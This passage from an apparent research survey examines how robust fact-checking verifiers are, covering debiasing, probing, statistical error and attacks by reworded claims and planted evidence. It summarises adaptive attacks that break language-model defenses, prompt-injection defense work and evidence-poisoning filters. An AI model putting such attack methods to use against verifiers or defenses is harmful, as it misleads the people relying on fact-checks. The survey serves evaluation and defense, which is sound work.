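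This reduced compression to 2.21, but on the first version of the Symmetric set it scored only 1.1 points higher than PoE, which is less than the usual variation between runs. Its advantage was clearer on ordinary FEVER claims, where it scored 87.1% and PoE scored 82.2%. How easily a probe can extract a cue therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a verifier resists it.

### Whether the verifier needs the cue

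A debiased verifier may still encode the shortcut and have only learned to give it less weight, which is worrying because a new attack or a little further training might make the verifier rely on it again. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that current debiasing methods make predictions less biased without producing unbiased representations, though they add that this isn't necessarily bad.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give a more benign explanation in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. They distinguish cues that are irrelevant to the correct label from cues that a reader needs but can't rely on alone. To estimate how necessary a cue is, they replaced it in a sample of 20 examples and checked how often the correct label changed. The estimate was 80% for negations and 0% for punctuation. To interpret "did not open" correctly, a verifier has to represent the "not" somewhere,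 so a probe should be able to find it.

If this is right, debiasing should erase a useless cue but keep a necessary one. Joshi and colleagues tested this on MNLI with RoBERTa. They created a useless cue by adding two exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples, and 90% of those examples were labeled "neutral". They also balanced the training data by discarding examples until each label was equally common among those with the cue.

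| Training method | Compression, negation | Compression, exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Balanced data | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| PoE | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Focal loss | 2.9 | 48.5 |

The results of balancing the data fit the prediction well, since exclamation marks became much harder for a probe to detect and negation stayed as easy to detect as before. The results for PoE and focal loss fit less well, because both methods left exclamation marks almost as detectable as before, even though they aren't needed to judge a sentence. So if a probe finds "not" in a verifier trained with PoE, the verifier may need the word to understand the claim, or PoE may have failed to remove it.

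### Removing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses a piece of information by deleting it. They train a linear probe to predict that information from the model's internal vectors, remove the direction the probe relies on, and repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measure how the model's own answers change. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions, because any damage to a vector can cause errors.

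They tried this on BERT's original task of predicting words. A probe could recognize the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting this information left BERT's accuracy at 94%. A probe could also recognize basic parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, with 92% accuracy. Deleting that information reduced BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting random directions reduced it only to 90%. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT depended on the information.

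In claim verification, a drop in accuracy after removing negation wouldn't show that a verifier relies on "not" alone, because a verifier that correctly compares the claim with the evidence also needs the negation. The pattern of answers would be more informative. Suppose the claim "The Tolven Bridge did not open in 1931" is paired once with evidence that it opened in 1931 and once with evidence that it opened in 1934. A verifier that relies on "not" alone answers "refuted" both times. Removing the negation may change its answer, but it will still give the same answer for both pairs, so it gets one pair right with or without the negation.

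A verifier that combines the negation with the evidence labels both pairs correctly. Without the negation, it treats the claim as "The Tolven Bridge opened in 1931" and gets both wrong. On Symmetric claims with negations, deleting the negation should therefore leave the first verifier's accuracy near 50% and push the second's far below that.

The layer where the deletion happens also matters. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, in which case deleting them at the last layer is too late. The same could be true of "not", so the test would have to cover several layers.

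Recent work on language models suggests the answer may be mixed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as it judged factual statements under instructions to answer deceptively. They split the model's internal activity into 16,384 features and ranked these by their importance to a truth probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

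Over five repetitions, removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1%. So the features found by the probe had some effect on the answers, but were a poor guide to which features mattered most. None of these papers reports a deletion experiment on a debiased FEVER verifier, so we don't know how much such a verifier still relies on the negations it encodes.

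### Margins of error

The probing results also depend on the Symmetric scores beside them, and those come from a small set. If a verifier gets a share *p* of *n* independent test items right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 60% on 712 Symmetric pairs has a 95% margin of error of 3.6 points either way. For a score of 67% on the 186 Triggers claims, the margin is almost 7 points. If two verifiers scored 57% and 61% on separate samples of 712 pairs, the margin on the difference would be 5.1 points, so the 4-point gain could be due to chance.

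Researchers usually test both verifiers on the same pairs, which can give a much tighter comparison. Pairs that both verifiers get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose the verifiers disagree on 100 pairs, and the new one is right on 64 of them. It gains 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. If they disagree on 250 pairs and the new one is right on 139, the gain is the same but the margin is about 4.3 points. The overall scores don't show which case applies, so readers can't work out the margin unless papers also publish the verifiers' answers or the number of disagreements.

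The pairs are also not independent. Schuster and colleagues built them in groups of four that share claims, evidence and a topic. If a topic is confusing or an annotator misunderstood the original evidence, errors may affect several pairs in the group at once. In the extreme case, where a verifier gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the 712 pairs provide no more information than 178 independent ones, and the margin of error at 60% accuracy doubles to 7.2 points.

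The grouping can also have the opposite effect. A verifier that uses only the claim gets exactly two pairs right in every group, so its score is 50% whichever groups are in the set. Real verifiers probably fall between these extremes. Calculating the margin from whole groups instead of single pairs would account for both effects.

### Variation between training runs

A verifier's score also changes when it is retrained with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the training examples. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, the standard deviation across seeds on the Symmetric set was 2.0 points for ordinary BERT and 3.9 for focal loss with a very small BERT as the weak model. With a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs of the same verifier would differ by more than 2.8 points about a third of the time. Comparing one run before debiasing with one run after therefore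 gives only weak evidence of a 3-point gain.

Averaging over five runs helps, but it doesn't always show which method is better. Focal loss gained 6.2 points on average, give or take almost 5, so some gain is likely. But six of the seven debiased verifiers scored between 60.5% and 62.2%, which is far too close to rank them.

Other papers found smaller variation on the Symmetric set. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5 points for both ordinary and debiased BERT. Variation is much larger on HANS, the word-overlap test. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, ordinary BERT averaged 38.9% on one part of HANS, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

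Training the verifier more times can't correct for an unrepresentative test set, because every run is tested on the same pairs. The margin of error from the choice of pairs stays about the same.

Results also vary with design choices. *Guide the Learner* (2023) found that its method did substantially better on the Symmetric set with a claim-only model than with a very small BERT given both texts. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, the same choice changed PoE's results by only half a point. *CausalAPM* (2023) also notes that the results of earlier debiasing methods varied a lot between experimental settings.

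### Choosing settings on the test set

Most debiasing methods have settings to choose, such as the exponent in focal loss. Schuster and colleagues at first released the Symmetric set only as a test set. Researchers also couldn't use FEVER's development data to find the setting that best removes a cue, because the cue helps on that data too. They could keep the default settings, guess, or pick the settings that scored best on the same test they then reported.

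Suppose a method has ten equally good settings, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers ran each setting once and reported the best score, it would be about 3 points too high on average, and most of that error would look like a gain from debiasing.

Papers differed in how much they relied on the test sets to choose settings. *Mind the Trade-off* left learned-mixin, the PoE variant with an adjustable weight, untuned because the challenge sets had no development data. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) acknowledges that its way of choosing settings assumes some knowledge of the test sets, but reports that a range of settings worked about equally well. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) chose its settings on HANS itself, following earlier work. Such choices can spread because later researchers often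 reuse settings known to work, as Mendelson and Belinkov did where they could.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows how methods can exploit a test set in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. In one popular benchmark, answers that are common in training for a given type of question are rare in the test, and vice versa. Most published methods exploited this pattern, and almost all used the test set to choose between models. Random guessing with the training frequencies inverted got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right without using the images, while the best published method in the comparison got 73%.

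That trick wouldn't work on the Symmetric set, where each claim appears with both labels. But choosing settings by their scores on this set can still favor a three-label verifier that has only learned to avoid answering "not enough information".

A similar selection happens between papers when dozens of them report results on one set. If 30 equally good methods each report an average of five runs, the best will look almost 2 points better than it is, again assuming a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers also build on the designs that did well, so the methods may gradually adapt to these particular pairs.

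The later split into a tuning half and a test half solves the simplest form of the problem, as long as researchers use the test half only once, at the end. It still can't show whether the chosen setting would work against another kind of attack.

### Difficulties that come with the test set

A test designed around one cue can be hard for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on inference pairs in which the first sentence doesn't imply the second, although they share most of their words. It got 56.2% of such pairs right in HANS and 93.6% in MNLI. HANS also requires understanding passive sentences and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so a low score on it can reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

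The Symmetric set may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since annotators invented much of its evidence and may have written it differently from Wikipedia's editors. A fair check would be to compare a verifier's score on the Symmetric set with its score on FEVER claims whose wording points to the wrong label. If it did much better on the FEVER claims, it would probably be having trouble with something in the Symmetric set besides claim-only cues.

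### Attackers who adapt to the defense

All of these test sets are fixed, but an adaptive attacker learns how a defense works and designs attacks to defeat it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers protecting Google's language model from instructions hidden in the text it reads, and treats non-adaptive attacks as useful only for a baseline. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses for language models.

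Fixed attacks can understate the danger because they are usually developed against undefended models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measured this effect for image classifiers. Attacks prepared on an undefended substitute model reduced defended classifiers' performance by at most 4.61%. When the substitute also had a defense, the figure rose to 17.19%. The Triggers claims can understate the danger for the same reason.

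No one seems to have published an adaptive attack on a verifier debiased with reweighting, PoE, confidence regularization, CrossAug or CLEVER. The 2024 CheckThat! contest comes closest, but its RoBERTa verifier had a defense against word substitutions, not claim-only cues.

An adaptive test would not be hard to set up. Attackers could repeat the search for trigger words on a PoE verifier, or list the phrases that now push it toward a wrong label. They could then write claims using those words and phrases, and people would check that the claims were labeled correctly.

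*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing AI agents' defenses that would also work well for claim verifiers. The attacker knows the defense, and the evaluators measure usefulness as well as successful attacks and state beforehand what each outcome would mean. Tests of verifiers should also have the same attackers spend as much effort on an undefended model as on the defended one, a comparison that the CheckThat! contest lacked.

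Even a good average against adaptive attackers doesn't measure how a model performs on its weakest cases. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that an image classifier with 90% accuracy under attack may still fail very easily on some images. They mislabeled 1% of the training images, choosing ones likely to be easy to attack. After adversarial training, small changes made the classifier predict the original label for 91% of the mislabeled images it had learned. An ordinary attack with the same limit on changes succeeded on 37% of normal images.

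Part of this gap probably comes from the attack's design, because it pushes each image back toward its true label, which the rest of the training data supports. The distinction between average and worst cases still matters for claim verifiers. A PoE verifier might withstand most attacks but fail on nearly every claim containing "failed to", so a robustness test should also report the success rate for each type of claim.

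## Stronger base models and language-model verifiers

Researchers tested most of these defenses on BERT, a model from 2018. Starting from a stronger model is a simpler way to improve a verifier, and on at least one set of attacks it helped more than any of the debiasing methods.

### Model size compared with training data

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained two sizes of ALBERT on the same data, which allows a fair comparison. The last column shows how often the verdict changed when they gave the model contrasting evidence.

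| Model and training data | FEVER 2.0 adversarial set | Symmetric set | Triggers set | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, FEVER | 62.0% | 81.2% | 3.3% | 56% |
| Larger, FEVER | 72.6% | 87.1% | 32.8% | 65% |
| Smaller, FEVER and VitaminC | 68.8% | 91.6% | 72.0% | 86% |
| Larger, FEVER and VitaminC | 80.9% | 94.8% | 65.6% | 91% |

When both models were trained on FEVER alone, the larger one scored 10.6 points higher on the FEVER 2.0 claims. Adding VitaminC's contrastive pairs to the smaller model's training data raised its score by 6.8 points. The largest gain from debiasing on these claims was 6.4 points, from CLEVER in Xu and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment used BERT and only two labels.

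On the other three tests, the training data mattered more than the size of the model. Training on VitaminC raised the smaller model's Symmetric score by 10.4 points, while switching to the larger model without VitaminC raised it by only 5.9. The larger model still kept its verdict in more than a third of the cases where the evidence changed. A larger model trained on FEVER evidently learns many of the same shortcuts as a smaller one.

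The gains from the two improvements are largely additive. Together they raised the FEVER 2.0 score by 18.9 points, and VitaminC helped the larger model slightly more than the smaller one. Training on VitaminC without FEVER raised the score by almost 10 points at either model size, but again greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims.

The larger model was not always more accurate. After training on VitaminC alone, it got about 36 fewer of the 186 Triggers claims right than the smaller model.

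Better pretraining, the general training a model receives before it is trained on FEVER, also helps. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, an untreated RoBERTa scored 3.5 points higher than an untreated BERT on the Symmetric test. That lead is larger than the gain from reweighting or plain PoE on the same version of the test set, but smaller than the gain from PoE with corrected probabilities. BERT matched the untreated RoBERTa, however, once Thorne and Vlachos added 708 Symmetric pairs to its training data.

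Their results for ESIM, the older network, show that a more advanced component can even make a verifier less robust. They tested ESIM with fixed word vectors and with ELMo, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Switching to ELMo barely changed accuracy on FEVER, from 79.9% to 80.2%, but lowered the Symmetric score from 68.4% to 64.0%.

### What changes with a language model

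A large language model can verify claims without fine-tuning on FEVER. The user describes the task and labels in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples, and supplies the claim and evidence. There is then no particular reason for the model to associate "did not" with "refuted", unless it learned the association from FEVER examples in its pretraining text.

A stronger base model alone does not make a verifier use the evidence well. In 2021, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay tested GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, on a handful of claims. It responded to changes in the evidence much less reliably than their small ALBERT verifiers trained on VitaminC.

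Models have improved greatly since then, but they also contain much more information about the claims. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checking websites had investigated. The model got 81.0% right with no evidence and 87.3% right with the evidence that human annotators had chosen, a difference of only four claims.

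A high claim-only score for BERT on FEVER mostly reflects the wording of the claims. Claude could equally score high because it knows about the events or even the published verdicts, so the usual check for claim-only cues is hard to interpret. Tests with fictional evidence, such as the Symmetric set, avoid this problem.

Language models can also have biases that don't come from fact-checking datasets. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, released in 2024, labeled more than 85% of the claims in a climate dataset as refuted, although fewer than 20% of them were. Without evidence, its accuracy was 24%, about the same as random guessing. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that the model tends to treat any claim about the climate as false. This bias is also a claim-only cue, but rebalancing FEVER's phrases would not remove it because it doesn't come from FEVER.

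Older language models could also give inconsistent verdicts while sounding convincing. Lu and Liu asked Llama 2 whether some evidence contradicted a claim about a politician's share of the vote in a 2010 primary. Of the four answers they show, two were yes and two were no. When they told the model which answer to give, it wrote a fluent explanation for either one.

### Typos, look-alike letters and reworded claims

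*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tests whether language models can still verify FEVER claims correctly after small changes to the claims but not the evidence. It lists 17 kinds of change, or 16 if contractions and expansions count as one. Some imitate ordinary writing, such as "didn't" for "did not", numbers spelled out as words, or a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. Others swap, repeat or drop letters, replace letters with similar-looking characters, or spell words as they sound.

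Mamta and Cocarascu tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Gemma, all small models from 2023 and 2024. They prompted each model in three ways: with instructions alone, with two examples of each label, and with a request to think step by step. For comparison, they also fine-tuned BERT on FEVER. They conclude that both BERT and the language models lack robustness even to simple changes. Avoiding training on FEVER was therefore not enough to make the language models robust.

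Some of the changes may have altered what the claims mean. In one of Mamta and Cocarascu's examples, the program replaces an adjective with a synonym, turning the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard". No film has that name, so a verifier that no longer labels the claim "supported" has arguably made no mistake.

More capable systems seem to resist such edits better. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied four of the FactEval changes to three fact-checking systems that use language models and search the web. The changes succeeded in only 4% to 12% of cases. One system refused to judge many of the claims with letters replaced by numbers and symbols, because it could not interpret them. Ou and colleagues left that result out and noted that people would struggle to read those claims too.

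Attacks can still succeed, however. Ou and colleagues also developed new rewrites that lowered one system's accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%.

### Rewrites that no longer make the same claim

Language models can rewrite a whole sentence fluently, which makes it easier to change its meaning without anyone noticing. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much this inflates reported attack success rates. They start from false claims that a verifier correctly labels "refuted". The usual success rate counts every rewrite that changes the verifier's label, while theirs also requires the rewrite to still make the original false claim.

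One claim is that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, while the evidence gives 2007. A rewrite by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 attributed the 2010 date to insider reports. It changed the verifier's answer and counts as valid because it kept the false date. A rewrite by Mistral changed the date to 2007 and added that some insiders believed filming took place in 2005. This also changed the verifier's answer, but the rewrite no longer contained the original false claim.

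AtomEval checks rewrites automatically. It breaks the original claim into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates or negations. A second model then tests whether the rewrite still implies every statement. The rewrite may add information, but it can't drop or weaken the original claim.

Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five ways. They fine-tuned two verifiers on FEVER, BERT and the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, and tested the rewritten claims on both. The table shows the success rates for two of the five kinds of rewrite.

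| Kind of rewrite | Written by | Gemma, all successes | Gemma, valid only | BERT, all successes | BERT, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complex claim | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
| More complex claim | Mistral | 68.3% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| Details removed | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Details removed | Mistral | 78.4% | 0.3% | 49.9% | 0.0% |

When only valid successes are counted, Mistral's most successful attack on Gemma works on just one of 375 claims. Removing the date from the claim about *Reign Over Me*, for example, could leave only that it is an American film. The evidence supports that, so the verifier would be right to change its answer and the attack would not count as a valid success.

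The filter also changes which attacker looks stronger. With more complex claims, Mistral fooled BERT far more often than GPT-4.1 did, but GPT-4.1 had more than three times as many valid successes. Common checks on rewrites would not have shown this. When Cen and colleagues kept only the rewrites that a standard measure scored as similar to the original, GPT-4.1's success rate against Gemma on claims with details removed fell only from 41.1% to 40.3%.

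AtomEval's validity judgments matched human judgments on 87.5% of 400 sampled rewrites. The tool was more likely to accept a changed claim than to reject a faithful one, so some of the valid success rates may still be too high.

Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 invalid rewrites, 20 that had fooled BERT and 20 that had fooled Gemma. All 40 repaired versions passed AtomEval's check, but only seven still fooled BERT and two still fooled Gemma, so much of the rewrites' apparent success had depended on changing the claim.

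Averaged over both rewriters and all five kinds of rewrite, valid attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time against BERT and 4.8% against Gemma. Both verifiers were trained on FEVER, so the difference probably comes mostly from Gemma's size and pretraining. The attackers wrote only one version of each claim and got no feedback from the verifier, so a persistent attacker would probably do better against both.

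### Fine-tuning language models against attacks

Ou and colleagues suggest fine-tuning language models on pairs of original and attacked claims, but they don't test the idea. It is unclear whether this training would protect against other kinds of attacks or mainly teach the model to recognize the rewrites it had seen.

The AtomEval results show that such training could go wrong if a program collects every rewrite that fools the verifier and gives each one the original claim's label. A claim that *Reign Over Me* dates from 2007 would enter the training data as "refuted", next to evidence that gives the same year, and the verifier would learn to reject a true claim. Its measured success against similar "attacks" might even improve, because the test would contain the same wrong labels.

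Other experiments have fine-tuned language models on counterfactual examples, which are related to attacks but not the same. Lu and Liu trained Llama 2 this way in 2024 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Llama 2 first wrote an explanation for the correct verdict and one for the wrong verdict. Training then minimized

−log σ( β · [ log( π(*good*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*good*) ) − log( π(*bad*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*bad*) ) ] )

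Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π<sub>old</sub> is the probability it gave before this training. β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

The loss depends only on how likely the good answer is relative to the bad one, so it still falls if the good answer becomes half as likely and the bad one a tenth as likely. Lu and Liu therefore added two constraints that push the good answer's probability up and the bad answer's down, each by at least its own set amount.

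They also had the model attempt each example several times before training. Examples it usually got right contributed more training pairs, while those it always got wrong contributed only a minimum number. This may keep the model from learning from faulty examples, but it would be an odd choice for a defense, because the most successful attacks would contribute the fewest training pairs.

The small gain Lu and Liu report from adding counterfactual examples is weak evidence about robustness, because they tested their verifier on claims that need several pieces of evidence, not on attacks. Deng and colleagues came closer to testing robustness by training on examples with missing evidence, but their test removed evidence in the same way as the training. Neither experiment shows how a fine-tuned language model handles a kind of attack it wasn't trained on, or whether training on attacks would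 make it perform worse on its original task, as often happened with smaller verifiers.

### Fine-tuned and language-model verifiers on new topics

Usmanova and colleagues compared nine methods on four datasets in August 2026, leaving out FEVER because of its size. They did not use adversarial claims, so their study tests whether systems can handle different topics and writing styles, not whether they resist attacks.

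The table shows accuracy for four of the methods. Longformer is a fine-tuned model similar to RoBERTa that can process longer texts. SANCTUARY finished second in a 2025 fact-checking contest based on AVeriTeC.

| Method | AVeriTeC (claims from the web) | SciFact (biomedical claims) | ClimateCheck (social media) | ClimateFEVER (climate claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, claim only | 57.5% | 46.1% | 61.8% | 44.1% |
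| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 64.0% | 47.0% | 53.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with retrieved evidence | 70.8% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| SANCTUARY with retrieved evidence | 70.9% | 70.2% | 37.0% | 44.6% |

No method did best on every dataset. SANCTUARY led clearly on SciFact, but on ClimateCheck it was almost 25 points behind a model that saw no evidence. A simple classifier based on word counts in the claim scored 60.2% on ClimateCheck, so that dataset probably contains strong claim-only cues, as FEVER does.

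The study doesn't show whether fine-tuned verifiers are better than language models, because its fine-tuned models saw only the claims. A fair comparison would give both the same evidence. Two Claude models reviewed 40 of the errors, and both judged 38% of them to be labeling mistakes or debatable cases, so Usmanova and colleagues treat gaps of less than about 5 points as noise.

The quality of the evidence made a larger difference. Giving the Llama models the annotators' evidence instead of retrieved documents raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the dataset and model size. Claude Opus 4.8 got only 38.1% of the AVeriTeC claims right with retrieved evidence, less than half its score without any evidence. A second round of searching when the model was unsure raised this to 47.6%.

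Usmanova and colleagues take the low score as a sign of poor retrieval. Claude may still have judged the evidence well. If a search returns irrelevant pages, "not enough information" is the right answer, but it counts as an error when the dataset's label is "refuted". A verifier would have scored higher by ignoring the pages and relying on memory, but that would be worrying in a system that is supposed to judge claims by their evidence.

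### Planted evidence

Attackers can also plant false evidence in the sources a verifier searches. Training on reworded claims does not protect against this, because a verifier that interprets the planted evidence correctly will still reach the wrong verdict.

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) proposes a filter called GLAD to remove planted evidence. GLAD scores each of the 20 sentences that a search returns by how well its meaning and vocabulary fit the others, then passes only the ten that fit best to the verifier. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted false sentences. On a dataset of political claims, where planted evidence had roughly halved the verifier's F1 score, GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the loss. It made almost no difference when there was no planted evidence.

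An earlier filter, RAGDefender, detected 94% of planted text in its developers' tests but only 27% to 38% in tests by Qazi and colleagues. Its developers tested it on awkward, machine-optimized passages, whereas Qazi and colleagues used fluent ones written by a language model.

GLAD may have a similar weakness, since the attackers it was tested against did not know about the filter. Qazi and colleagues also planted false sentences only in the training evidence for the verifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, and kept the evidence for the test claims clean. The gains in F1 therefore show that GLAD can protect a verifier during training, but they don't show whether it can protect a trained verifier from false evidence found during a search.
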